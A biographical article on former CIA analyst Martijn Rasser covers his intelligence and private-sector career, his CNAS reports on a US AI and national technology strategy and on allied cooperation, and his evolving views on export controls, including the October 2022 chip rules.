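# Martijn Rasser: Career and Main Publications

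## Education, CIA service and private-sector work before 2019

Martijn Rasser is a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who writes about technology competition between the United States and China. Much of his published work concerns export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software, technology or services abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules for civilian technology. Rasser argued for many of his positions on export controls while at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. He joined CNAS in 2019, after roughly eleven years at the CIA and four in private firms.

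| Period | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| about 2004–2015 | CIA | Intelligence officer and analyst, with posts at the Pentagon, in Iraq and elsewhere in the Middle East |
| 2015–about 2017 | Muddy Waters Capital, an investment research firm | Chief of staff |
| about 2017–2019 | Kyndi, an AI startup | Director of analysis |
| 2019–2023 | CNAS | Senior fellow; from June 2021 also director of the Technology and National Security Program |
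| 2023–2025 | Datenna, a Dutch intelligence company | Managing director, later also chief strategy officer |
| since 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation | Senior adviser, then vice president for technology leadership |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. CNAS's press release on his promotion, *Martijn Rasser Named Director of the Technology and National Security Program* (2021), confirms that he joined the think tank in 2019 but gives no dates for his earlier career. An alumni note in his college's Bates Magazine (2017) says he joined Muddy Waters in 2015 and lists the CIA as his previous employer. The years 2004 and 2017 come only from Stackforce's *Martijn Rasser*, a machine-compiled career profile, so they are approximate. The profile agrees with the better sources on 2015, 2019 and June 2021, which is some reason to trust its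 other dates.

The staff page of Rasser's current employer, SCSP's *Who We Are*, lists Datenna among his earlier jobs, though short descriptions of him sometimes put SCSP before Datenna. *Martijn Rasser*, a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, places his time at Datenna after CNAS.

### Education

Rasser earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Bates College, a liberal arts college in Maine, and a master's in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington. Stackforce dates the degrees to 1998 and 2005. If those dates are right, he was already working for the CIA when he finished at Georgetown. The official biographies mention no job between the two degrees.

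Neither of his degrees is technical, so he presumably learned what he knows about chips or machine learning at work. That isn't unusual among people who write on technology policy, but it matters here because his later arguments depend on what a foreign chip industry can build.

Rasser probably wrote *Dutch Response to Moluccan Terrorism, 1970-1978* (Rasser, 2005), a twelve-page article published in *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism* in late 2005. It appeared under the name Martijn Rasser, and its subject and date fit a new security studies graduate with a Dutch name. The article examines four attacks in the Netherlands by radicals who wanted an independent state in the Moluccas, islands in what is now Indonesia that were once part of a Dutch colony. The attackers took hostages, and the Dutch government refused any substantial concession but kept negotiating for as long as it took, with psychologists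 supervising the talks. The article assesses the strengths and weaknesses of this "Dutch Approach" and its implications for counterterrorism in the 2000s. It does not deal with technology, but its subject fits the counterterrorism post that Rasser later held in Iraq.

### The CIA and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of Rasser's government career is two sentences in the CNAS press release. It describes him as "a senior intelligence officer and analyst" who covered new technologies abroad, innovation, and weapons development. He was a senior adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, special adviser to a high-ranking commander in the Middle East, and chief counterterrorism liaison to an American military unit in Iraq. He was also vice chairman of a National Intelligence Council working group. The release gives no dates for these posts, and their order is unclear.

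CIA analysts read what the agency collects (agents' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images, published research) and write assessments for officials; they don't recruit or run spies. When they assess a foreign weapons programme, they usually try to work out how far it has got, which parts the country cannot make itself, and when it might produce a usable weapon. Emerging technologies are harder to judge because the same chip or laser may end up in a consumer product or a missile, and its developers may not know which.

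The Office of the Secretary of Defense is the mostly civilian staff that helps the secretary run the Pentagon, including its policy, budgets and weapons purchases. Intelligence officers who serve there are normally on loan from their agency. They help officials judge the intelligence on a question and take officials' questions back to the agency. An adviser to a military commander does much the same job at a headquarters abroad.

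A counterterrorism liaison works closer to the fighting. In Iraq, such an officer would typically have given the agency's information about an insurgent network to the soldiers hunting it, and brought back the phones, papers and prisoners' statements the soldiers collected. The liaison also keeps the two organisations from unknowingly chasing the same man. The National Intelligence Council produces the joint judgements of all the US intelligence agencies, the best known of which are the National Intelligence Estimates. Its working groups bring together specialists from several agencies, and a vice chairman helps run the meetings and get the members to agree on a text. The biographies leave out what Rasser's group worked on.

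The Review Commission's biography and *Martijn Rasser, Center for a New American Security (CNAS)*, a profile from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, repeat the CNAS wording almost exactly. The three documents should therefore be treated as one account, which most likely came from Rasser himself. Former CIA officers must submit what they write about their service, including résumés, to an agency board before they publish it. That may explain why the phrasing is so general and hardly changes from one employer to the next. The board checks these texts for secrets and doesn't confirm how important an officer's role was.

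Rasser's service as a CIA officer isn't in serious doubt. Words such as "senior" and "chief" are less certain, since they come from organisations with an interest in presenting an impressive colleague. Nobody outside the government can check which classified assessments he wrote, whether they proved right, or whether any official acted on them. When he later writes about China's technological weaknesses, his CIA years are a reason to think he has handled such questions before, but they aren't evidence for any particular conclusion.

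### The 2021 interview on the CIA's reorganisation

Rasser commented publicly on the CIA again in October 2021, when he was at CNAS. On 7 October, CIA director William Burns announced a reorganisation that followed reviews of the agency's work on China, technology, people and partnerships. Burns was creating a China Mission Center, a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, the post of chief technology officer, and a Technology Fellows programme to bring in outside experts for one or two years (CIA, 2021). He also promised to shorten the time it takes to join the agency.

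A mission center puts the CIA's work on one target or problem under a single head. According to *CIA creates working group on China as threats keep rising* (2021), an Associated Press story published by PBS, the agency had fewer than a dozen of these centers, and the China center was to have weekly meetings at director level. The technology center covered a broader range of subjects, including new and emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health.

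Most reporters wrote about the China center. Five days after the announcement, *Martijn Rasser on CIA and Emerging Technology* (Patja, Priess and Rasser, 2021), an episode of the Lawfare Podcast, discussed the technology measures, including a new corporate board for technology inside the agency. The interviewer, David Priess, was also a former CIA officer. Rasser was a natural guest because he had followed foreign technology at the agency and then worked at a startup in Silicon Valley, where the CIA now hoped to borrow people.

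The measures addressed a real problem, because private companies now develop much of the technology that an intelligence service needs to understand, and they pay better and hire faster than the government does. Fellowships partly solve this by letting an engineer serve for a year or two without giving up a career. But security vetting is slow, and someone who stays for a year may spend much of it learning how the service works. Putting technology in one center with climate and health could also have reduced the attention it received.

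The agency did carry out the main changes. In April 2022 it named Nand Mulchandani as its first chief technology officer (CIA, 2022). He had more than 25 years of experience in Silicon Valley and the Defense Department. In *A CIA Veteran on the Agency's Technology Mission*, Patel looks back on the technology center, which she helped set up in 2022 and then led. The biography printed with her interview describes the center's purpose as using emerging technologies for American strategic advantage, without mentioning climate or health.

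### Muddy Waters Capital

Rasser left the government in 2015 for Muddy Waters Capital, a San Francisco firm that investigates companies it suspects of fraud and bets against their shares. The Economist's *How to detect business fraud* traces the method to the firm's founder, Carson Block. In 2010 Block was living in China when his father asked him to look at Orient Paper, a Chinese company listed in New York. Block doubted the company's filings, and more so after visiting a factory. He bet against the stock to cover his costs, then published his findings. The share price collapsed, and lawsuits followed.

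The bet is a short sale. Suppose a share trades at $10. The short-seller borrows one, sells it for $10 and publishes the report. If the price drops to $4, the short-seller buys a share back, returns it to the lender and keeps $6, minus the borrowing fee. If the price rises to $15, the short-seller loses $5. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no limit on how high a share price can go.

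Defenders of the practice say it pays for detective work that nobody else would fund. Companies pay their own auditors, and most investors would rather not hear that their shares are worthless. Critics object that the short-seller makes money when readers believe the report, whether or not it is true. A short-seller who is wrong in public can lose heavily, but that is a weak check if the price falls before anyone has had time to test the claims.

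Block was still interested in China about three years after Rasser left. In a letter to the US securities regulator, *Roundtable on Emerging Markets*, Block (2020) argued that China-based companies were committing fraud "on a stunning scale" in American markets and that the American and Chinese legal systems were "fundamentally incompatible".

Rasser's exact role at Muddy Waters is unclear. His biographies give his title, chief of staff, and describe the firm's business, but they don't credit him with any investigation. A chief of staff generally works for the head of an organisation, keeps projects moving, decides what needs the boss's attention and handles whatever falls between departments. The job may or may not involve research. People at Muddy Waters dug through Chinese company filings, and Datenna, where Rasser later worked, also studies Chinese companies through public records. He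 must at least have seen how such work was done at Muddy Waters, but it would be a guess to say he did any of it himself.

### Kyndi

From about 2017, Rasser was director of analysis at Kyndi, a small startup in Palo Alto, California, that had launched in 2014. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Kyndi raises $8.5M to help companies predict the future* (2017), that year's round brought Kyndi's total funding to $12 million, and the company had doubled in size since its launch, though it declined to give the numbers.

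Kyndi offered a product for "horizon scanning", the search for early signs of important change. The University of Toronto's *Kyndi*, a page on startups, describes the company's first product as a tool for tracking and anticipating new scientific and technical concepts by automated analysis of the research literature. Software of this type generally scans very large numbers of papers, identifies the concepts in them and tracks how often each one appears and alongside which others. For example, a material that appears in a handful of chemistry papers one year and in hundreds of battery papers three years later deserves a closer look. Researchers follow fashion and funding, however, so a burst of papers may be weak evidence that a technology will ever work, and a person still has to judge whether it will.

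This resembled the CIA work described in Rasser's biographies, except that software did the reading. Stackforce lists him in the Washington area rather than Palo Alto, which would suit a job dealing with government customers, but no biography specifies his duties.

Kyndi also promoted its software's ability to explain its answers, advertising an "Explainable AI" platform for government, finance and healthcare. In EPRI's *Kyndi, Inc*, a company listing from an electric power research institute, it called its products the opposite of the "black box", a system whose answers nobody can trace. ThinkND's *AI Has Some Explaining to Do*, from the University of Notre Dame, recounts a demonstration in which Kyndi's founder, Ryan Welsh, fed the program hundreds of Apple's earnings reports and financial analyses, then asked it questions. The program was meant to read the documents and justify an answer,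 where a search engine would have returned links. Chatbots have since made that ordinary, but in 2017 it was a reasonable thing to offer intelligence analysts, who have to defend their judgements to sceptical officials and can't do so just by citing a computer's output.

Rasser's biographies don't present him as an AI engineer or connect any article on AI to his time at the company. CNAS lists *Foreign Policy*, *Lawfare*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and *Scientific American* among the outlets that have published him, and SEMI adds *The National Interest*, but neither gives titles or dates.

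He left for CNAS in 2019, in May according to Stackforce. Kyndi's next big investment came just afterwards, and Intel Capital's *Explainable AI” Platform Startup Kyndi raises $20 million in Series B funding* (2019) reported it that July.

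## The case for a national technology strategy, made at CNAS from 2019 to 2023

When Rasser joined CNAS as a senior fellow, Paul Scharre, a writer on AI and warfare, ran its Technology and National Security Program. Rasser took over the programme in June 2021, after Scharre had become the centre's director of studies, and left in spring 2023. In those four years he mainly argued that the US government dealt with important technologies one at a time, usually in reaction to China, and should plan for them together.

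He did most of this work with others, above all Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen, two younger researchers in the programme. He is listed first on the four main reports, but their title pages don't credit chapters to individual authors, so readers can rarely tell which proposals began with him.

According to a biography from the 2020 presidential campaign, Rasser informally advised Joe Biden's campaign, which could mean anything from a couple of phone calls to regular memos. This role is relevant when reading his work from that year, but it is not evidence that any later Biden policy came from him.

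### A plan for AI

Rasser finished his first year at CNAS by publishing *The American AI Century* (2019) with Lamberth, Riikonen, Scharre, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and an intern, Chelsea Guo. At the launch, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Scharre credited Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen in particular with working out the report's 25 recommendations. Lamberth presented the recommendations on talent, and Riikonen presented those on technology theft.

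Rasser and his co-authors thought the United States was relying on old investments. Federal spending on research and development had fallen from about 1.2 per cent of national income in 1976 to 0.7 per cent in 2018, while China's spending rose. The Trump administration had announced an AI initiative in February 2019 but set no budget targets for it. The report's recommendations fall into seven groups: research and development, talent, illicit technology transfer, hardware, norms for the use of AI, government readiness, and standards and measurement.

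CNAS's largest figure was for AI research, on which it wanted the government to spend $25 billion a year by 2025, five times the 2020 level. It argued that this was affordable, at less than 19 per cent of the federal research budget, and had a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which cost a total of $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Those comparisons show that the government could find the money, but not what $25 billion would buy that $10 billion would not. A White House advisory council called for $10 billion by 2030, as VentureBeat reported in *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. Federal spending did not reach the CNAS target, and the large rise in AI spending after 2019 came from private companies.

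The paper called on Congress to raise the annual limit of 85,000 H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners temporarily, and to drop the limit for people with advanced degrees. Applications had peaked at 236,000 in 2017. The paper also proposed a new visa for graduate students in AI. A student would pass security vetting and promise to work in the field in the United States for ten years, then get a conditional green card that allowed a job with any employer. Permanent residence or citizenship would follow after the ten years. The paper answered the usual objection, that the H-1B limit protects American workers, by arguing that demand for AI specialists far exceeded the number of Americans available, though it acknowledged that nobody could measure the shortage exactly. In September 2025, President Trump moved policy in the opposite direction by imposing a $100,000 fee on new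 H-1B petitions.

The report recommends welcoming foreign researchers while screening them more strictly. Consular officers would be able to refuse visas to people who showed warning signs of espionage, and the FBI would revive an advisory board with universities that it had disbanded in 2018. The report warns against profiling Chinese students, partly because more than half of the top AI researchers in the United States were foreign nationals.

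The plan covered hardware because few universities or startups could afford the computing power that AI needs. The computing for one DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, cost around $35 million. Rasser and his co-authors proposed more federal support for researchers' access to cloud computing and tax incentives for companies that donated it, but they set no total amount. They also wanted the United States and its allies to jointly control sales of chipmaking machines to China. They called for money to re-equip existing American chip plants and a consortium of allies to share the cost of new ones, at $10–20 billion each.

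Congress subsidised chipmaking in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which CNAS (2022) described as a law to boost American semiconductor research, development and production. Most of the money went to new plants in the United States, which the 2019 paper had called very expensive, and the allied consortium never formed. The law loosely resembles the paper's proposal, but many other people were asking for chip subsidies by then.

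The paper warned that people could misuse AI systems, that systems could behave unexpectedly, and that competition could tempt developers to rush and skimp on precautions. It recommended that the government work with safety researchers and fund research on explainable systems and ways to measure robustness. A new White House subcommittee would devise tests and decide which ones companies could run themselves and which needed government testers. The paper gave no budget for these proposals. It also called for Washington to agree with other democracies on acceptable uses of AI and to tighten export rules on face, voice and gait recognition, because China was using such tools against the Uyghurs.

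These worries are hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If a race leads developers to cut corners, a fivefold budget increase to keep America ahead could make that worse. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, came closest to an answer in his foreword, arguing that a leading country can shape how others use the technology. That is reassuring only if the leader is willing to be careful even when it means losing some of its lead.

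The Commerce Department later set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It does some of the proposed measuring, but it is an office that tests advanced models rather than a committee that coordinates agencies.

### From AI to all important technologies

Rasser and Lamberth widened the argument in CNAS's *Taking the Helm* (2021), which they wrote with a grant from a US Air Force office. They defined a national technology strategy as a single framework in which the government plans, carries out and updates its technology policies. It would cover research funding, education, immigration, taxes, regulation and export controls, so that, for example, one department would not turn away engineers another was paying to train.

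The government would first decide where it wanted the country to be in 20, 30 or 40 years. It would then sort technologies by how good the United States needed to be at each, since the authors thought the country couldn't afford to lead in everything.

| Category | Aim | The report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge | Have the most advanced capabilities in the world | Microelectronics, AI, quantum computing |
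| World-class | Be among the best, with some special strengths | Telecommunications, biotechnology |
| Fast follower | Let others go first, then invest in what looks promising | None |
| Over-the-horizon | Fund basic research across all fields, as insurance against surprises | None |

The examples are only illustrations, because Rasser and Lamberth wanted to describe how officials should choose and leave the choice to them. Policies would then fall under four headings: promoting American research and skills, protecting existing advantages, working with allies as partners, and planning for regular revisions. The strategy would need revisions because forecasts of technology are so often wrong.

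The main targets were to raise federal research spending from about 0.7 per cent of national income in 2020 to at least 2 per cent by 2030, and total research spending, public and private, from under 3 per cent to at least 4.5 per cent. Nearly all of the increase would therefore be public money. In an economy the size of America's in 2020, about $21 trillion, the federal target would mean raising annual spending from about $150 billion to $420 billion. Federal research spending has since stayed well below 1 per cent of national income.

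Rasser and Lamberth's proposal for a National Research Cloud, which would give academics access to computing power and government data, fared better. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot of a similar program, the National AI Research Resource. Rasser and Lamberth had credited the idea to Stanford University and a federal commission, so the pilot is little evidence of their own influence.

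Many economists would object to the whole project because they think governments are bad at choosing industries. Officials know less than investors, lobbyists influence them, and they find it hard to stop funding failures. Rasser and Lamberth responded to the version of this argument made by Charles Schultze, formerly President Carter's chief economic adviser. They agreed with him that propping up declining industries and directing individual firms were mistakes. They wanted public money for research, education and infrastructure, spread among universities and companies that compete for it. Washington had funded much of the early work behind the internet and satellite navigation in that way, and they regarded the hands-off policy since the 1980s as the exception in American history.

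The reply works well for basic research, where private investors can't capture most of the benefit and so underinvest. It is weaker for the leading-edge category. Deciding that the country must be first in quantum computing but can follow in another field is picking a winner, even if the government names no company. Rasser and Lamberth also allowed for direct intervention in an industry at critical moments, and their best example was SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip firms. The Pentagon's research agency gave it about $870 million over eight years from the late 1980s, the industry matched the money, and American chipmakers recovered from Japanese competition by the mid-1990s. Rasser and Lamberth conceded that SEMATECH's exact effect was hard to measure but wrote that it had "certainly contributed". It may have, but a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success with microprocessors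 also helped. Their history includes no comparable account of a failure, such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 and abandoned about five years later.

Two months after *Taking the Helm*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, published its final report. The commissioners requested $40 billion, which they called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Rasser reviewed the report the same day in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He judged it concrete and comprehensive, and he expected it to shape the government's AI strategy for years, particularly at the Pentagon. Above all, he welcomed it as the start of a general technology strategy.

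The commissioners had made a similar proposal themselves, calling in one chapter of the NSCAI report for a comprehensive strategy for technologies associated with AI. Rasser was also a friendly reviewer. Work, the commission's vice chair, had once run CNAS and had written the foreword to Rasser's 2019 report.

By that summer Washington had plenty of proposals. Some were excellent, but "too many get lost in the noise", as a follow-up from CNAS (2021) put it, and the government had no way to combine them. It has mostly continued to write separate plans. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted by CNAS (2025), opens by comparing AI to the space race, as Work did in 2019, but the comparison is too common in Washington to trace to anyone in particular.

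Rasser was more willing to use the words "industrial policy" in CNAS's *Reboot* (2022), written with Lamberth, Hannah Kelley and Ryan Johnson. By then the pandemic had exposed weak supply chains, and democracies had imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine. *Reboot* concluded that companies, left to themselves, don't supply everything the country needs. It called for the president to explain what winning the competition with China would mean, a task force to decide how to measure success, and a deputy national security adviser with the staff to change policies that weren't working.

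This was a better answer to Schultze's objection, because it dealt with what happens after officials choose badly. But the authors also urged leaders to "embrace risk, tolerate failure, and trust the process". Research does need that kind of patience. Defenders of a subsidy programme can ask for the same patience long after the programme has stopped being useful. Unless someone sets a test at the start for ending the programme, officials will struggle to tell whether it needs more time or is no longer useful.

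### Cooperation among democracies

All of these plans involve allies because no country, including the United States, makes everything an advanced economy needs. CNAS's *Common Code* (2020) was Rasser's most detailed proposal for working with them. He wrote it with Riikonen and Monika Bochert of CNAS, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, and Shin Oya of the Asia-Pacific Initiative in Tokyo. Schmidt Futures funded the work, as MERICS's *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy* acknowledges. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who founded Schmidt Futures, also chaired the NSCAI.

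Rasser and his co-authors proposed a technology alliance of ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. The European Union would be a member without a vote, and India might join later. Members needed large economies, broad technical abilities and a commitment to democracy and human rights. The alliance would operate without a treaty. Leaders and ministers would meet once a year to set the direction, and senior officials would meet every quarter to set goals. Lower officials and specialists would meet as needed. Decisions would require consensus, with one vote for each country.

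The alliance would start with supply chains, export controls on chipmaking equipment, investment in digital networks, technical standards, and rules for surveillance technology. Joint research and the flow of data between members would come later.

Its members' interests differed from the start. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies earned a great deal from China, and because decisions required consensus, any government could block a measure that hurt its own firms. Europe and the United States also disagreed about privacy. Three months before the report appeared, the EU's highest court had struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Taiwan was not on the list, although it did over 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking, according to Rasser's 2019 report.

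The authors proposed starting with a small, informal group. They considered consensus necessary to keep members from returning to quarrels and improvised decisions, and thought the alliance could adopt other voting systems once it had proved itself. An informal group is easier to start than a treaty organisation, but it works best where members already agree, and on China they often didn't. Even chip subsidies, which everyone liked, led allies to bid against one another for the same factories, and a later CNAS toolkit on industrial policy (2022) recommended that the government "disarm on the subsidies race with allies".

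No ten-country alliance formed. In 2021 the United States and the EU set up a Trade and Technology Council, which covered several of the same subjects but included only the two of them. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group focused on chip and AI supply chains, with Japan and South Korea among its first members. Its purpose is closer to that of *Common Code*, but Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined in January 2026, would not have met the paper's requirement that members be democracies. Governments evidently found it easier to cooperate on particular supplies with any country that could contribute than to form an alliance based on shared values.

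The *Common Code* programme also covered technical standards, which are specifications that companies agree to follow. Phones work across borders because networks share standards, while travellers need adapters because there are 15 kinds of wall socket. A company whose invention goes into a standard can collect licence fees from everyone who uses it. Rasser returned to the subject in August 2022 in *Help US Companies Compete Against China on Technology Standards*, a RealClearPolicy article written with Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They accused Beijing of corrupting the standard-setting process by ordering Chinese firms to vote as a bloc for a chosen company's technology, but gave no example.

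Rasser and Atkinson wanted Congress to let companies count the cost of work on international standards towards the research tax credit, which they thought simpler than grants. By an estimate they cite, keeping one engineer on this work costs a company about $300,000 a year, and companies do too little of it because everyone benefits from a good standard. The credit covers at most 20 per cent of a company's additional research spending, so it would return no more than $60,000 of that cost. That might persuade an undecided firm, but it would be far less than the support of a government willing to pay the full amount.

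Some specialists thought Washington's reaction could do more damage than China's conduct. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, warned that the United States might overreact and undermine the system it meant to defend. ITIF, Atkinson's own think tank, had similar doubts. In its *Sens. Warner, Blackburn New Bill Would Restore US Leadership* (2024), Nigel Cory argued that if others shut China out, it would develop its own standards, and American firms would have to adapt their products to each set. Rasser and Atkinson wanted more American engineers to take part in setting standards and had not proposed excluding anyone, so their position is compatible with Cory's. However, their talk of "standards wars" reflects the thinking that worried the critics.

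The Biden administration published a national standards strategy in 2023. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) faulted it for treating standards too much as a security matter and for consulting too little with the companies that employ most of the experts. CSIS's *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy* later reported that its implementation had stalled.

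## His position on export controls, from the 2020 warning to the 2023 testimony

In December 2020, Rasser warned that American export controls were increasingly counterproductive. He was criticizing how the government used them, and he included conditions for using them well. Two years later, he welcomed sweeping new controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. These met most of his conditions, though not the one he had put first, agreement with allies.

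### The 2020 warning

In CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), Rasser began with the fall in America's share of the world's research spending, from 69 per cent in 1960 to 28 per cent in 2018. The United States kept spending about 3 per cent of national income on research, but other countries, above all China, greatly increased their budgets. Rasser concluded that when Washington refuses to sell a technology, the buyer can now often get it from another country, copy it or steal it.

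Research spending is only a rough guide to that. The Netherlands does a small share of the world's research, yet the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Rasser's evidence from particular industries is more useful, and he used it to describe six unintended consequences of export controls.

| Consequence | One of Rasser's examples |
|---|---|
| American companies lose sales | Some small firms stop making controlled goods because compliance costs too much |
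| Foreign companies avoid American parts | In October 2020 ASML's chief executive said the firm was looking at non-American measuring tools |
| Foreign competitors take the business | European and Japanese firms kept selling chipmaking equipment to China when Washington restricted American sales, as a government audit found in 2002 |
| Joint research suffers | Britain considered leaving the F-35 fighter programme in 2005 over American limits on sharing technical data |
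| Indigenization, a country's effort to replace foreign technology with its own, speeds up | Chinese chipmakers worked harder on using home-grown or other non-American equipment |
| Companies cannot plan | The chipmaker Micron waited for licences to sell to China while American rivals decided they needed none |

His fullest example was the satellite industry. American firms' share of the world market fell from about 75 per cent before 1998, when new rules brought satellites under the controls on military exports, to less than half by 2012. In a Commerce Department survey, 35 per cent of nearly 1,000 respondents reported losing sales to export controls between 2009 and 2012. Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, and these often sold for more than American ones. The controls probably hurt the industry, but the figures don't show by how much, because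 Europe was building up its space industry anyway and companies have a reason to blame a regulation they dislike.

Rasser proposed three tenets for future controls. "Work with allies" meant that the United States should rarely act alone. "Raise the threshold" meant that it should use controls only where the other country could not get the technology elsewhere, and aim them at that country's efforts to develop the technology itself. "Reframe the goal" meant that it should use controls to protect chosen American advantages as part of a national technology strategy, and stop using them as a blunt instrument for winning concessions.

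Rasser wanted to aim controls at indigenization, but he also warned that controls speed it up. Resolving this tension requires finding a chokepoint, a product that a country needs and can get from only a few foreign suppliers. If China would need decades to replace such a product, trying harder gains it little in the meantime. The policy then depends on estimating how long replacement will take, which is difficult. Rasser noted that China had spent decades on chipmaking and jet engines "with limited progress".

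### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related services. Rasser defended the decision that December in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), a Lawfare article he wrote with Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export controls from 2010 to 2017. They divided the rule into five parts and pointed out several gaps.

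| Target | What the rule restricted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Supply of the most advanced graphics processors, and electronics containing them, to anyone in China | Chinese firms could still rent computing power abroad |
| Chipmaking equipment | American machines specific to advanced logic chips | Japanese and Dutch firms could develop substitutes |
| Services | Help from US persons for advanced chip factories in China | Foreign engineers at foreign companies could still help |
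| China's own equipment makers | American goods, software and technology for building any chipmaking machine | Foreign-made parts could still come from outside the United States |
| Supercomputers | Foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, if meant for Chinese supercomputers or 28 listed companies | None mentioned |

The ban on AI chips works through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to some goods made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines to make an AI chip, a dealer needs an American licence to send it to Shanghai, even if the chip never enters the United States. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covers every advanced AI chip.

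For logic chips, which do calculations, the threshold was 16/14 nanometres. Such figures name generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any part of the chip. Around this generation, most manufacturers switched from flat transistors to finFETs, which stand up from the surface like fins and let more transistors fit on a chip. The aim was to stop Chinese factories from advancing beyond the older technology, whereas earlier administrations had been content to keep China a few generations behind.

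Rasser and Wolf called the restriction on services a "quiet masterstroke". It applies to US persons, a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so a Chinese factory that loses its American engineers may struggle to run equipment it already owns. ASML and Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, took US persons off such work soon after the announcement.

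The equipment controls offered the most lasting leverage. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied 90 per cent of the machines for making advanced chips, and China depended on them entirely. But the three governments had to act together. Rasser and Wolf expected that Tokyo Electron and ASM International, a Dutch firm separate from ASML, could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months.

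The Dutch also had money at stake. ASMI expected the American controls to cut its sales in China by 40 per cent. China provided about 16 per cent of its $1.7 billion revenue, so the loss would be about $109 million, or 6.4 per cent of the total. ASMI could survive that, and Rasser and Wolf suggested orders from new American chip factories could make up for it. The harder problem was that the Dutch government didn't see the same danger. It would block sales to military users, but it considered machines that made mostly commercial chips too indirect a threat.

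### Two objections

Some critics thought Washington had acted too early. They argued that the computing power needed to train AI models was doubling about every ten months, so a later ban might have hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could count on this. China hides its progress, and researchers were looking for methods that need less computing power. Chinese firms could also rent computing power abroad.

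That is a good argument against waiting years for the perfect moment, but it doesn't show that October 2022 was better than the following spring, when Japan and the Netherlands might have been ready to join. A more immediate reason to act quickly was that Nvidia had just released the H100, a much better AI chip than its predecessor.

Other critics expected the controls to speed up China's development of its own chip industry. Rasser and Wolf agreed that Beijing would try harder, but wrote that "China cannot will its way to autarky". China had fallen well short of its 2015 targets, corruption had held back its chip industry, and it lacked skills and components that money alone could not provide. They accepted that foreign companies might remove American content from their products, and called this a calculated risk. They also warned that China might try to dominate the market for older chips,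 which are used in cars and appliances.

### Had he changed his mind?

The 2022 controls fit "raise the threshold" fairly well. They targeted the machines China found hardest to replace, and they applied to the whole country, which was consistent with Rasser's earlier view that controls on single companies are hard to enforce. But if Tokyo Electron could sell China a substitute within months, China still had another source, so the controls could fully meet this condition only if the allies joined.

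"Reframe the goal" was also mostly satisfied. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, and in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had announced a policy of keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The controls were therefore part of a plan that included domestic investment, even if the full national strategy Rasser wanted did not exist.

The condition "work with allies" was not met. The foreign direct product rule made allied consent less important for AI chips, but not for chipmaking equipment. Rasser's own 2020 report described an earlier attempt to restrict sales of this equipment to China, which failed largely because European and Japanese firms kept selling it. In 2022 he and Wolf treated allied agreement as something the government could obtain afterwards, judging the decision right "particularly if" allied cooperation came soon.

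Rasser had therefore kept his principles but become more willing to take a risk on the most important one. He had also decided that faster indigenization, which he had listed among the harms in 2020, was worth accepting.

The agreement came slowly and only in part. According to Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the three governments reached an informal deal in January 2023. Japan then expanded its controls on a broad range of equipment. The Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print chips with deep ultraviolet light, but didn't close important gaps until September 2024. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile, buying 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. China provided more than a third of the company's revenue that year, up from the nearly 15 per cent Rasser and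 Wolf had reported. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres were still asking allies to stop servicing such machines in China, which would close a gap similar to the one Rasser and Wolf had noticed in 2022.

Trade figures also support the 2020 warning. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compared unilateral American measures with monthly exports and found that sales of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose in response. The higher sales show that other suppliers filled the gap, though they don't prove that the machines went into advanced chip production.

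### The 2023 testimony

Rasser returned to the problem of allies on 13 April 2023, shortly after he left CNAS for Datenna. In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), he expected the Biden administration to win Dutch and Japanese support, but wrote that getting it after the fact was "not a sustainable way of operating". He proposed a new multilateral export control regime. The four existing regimes were designed to stop the spread of weapons, and Russia could block decisions in the three it belonged to.

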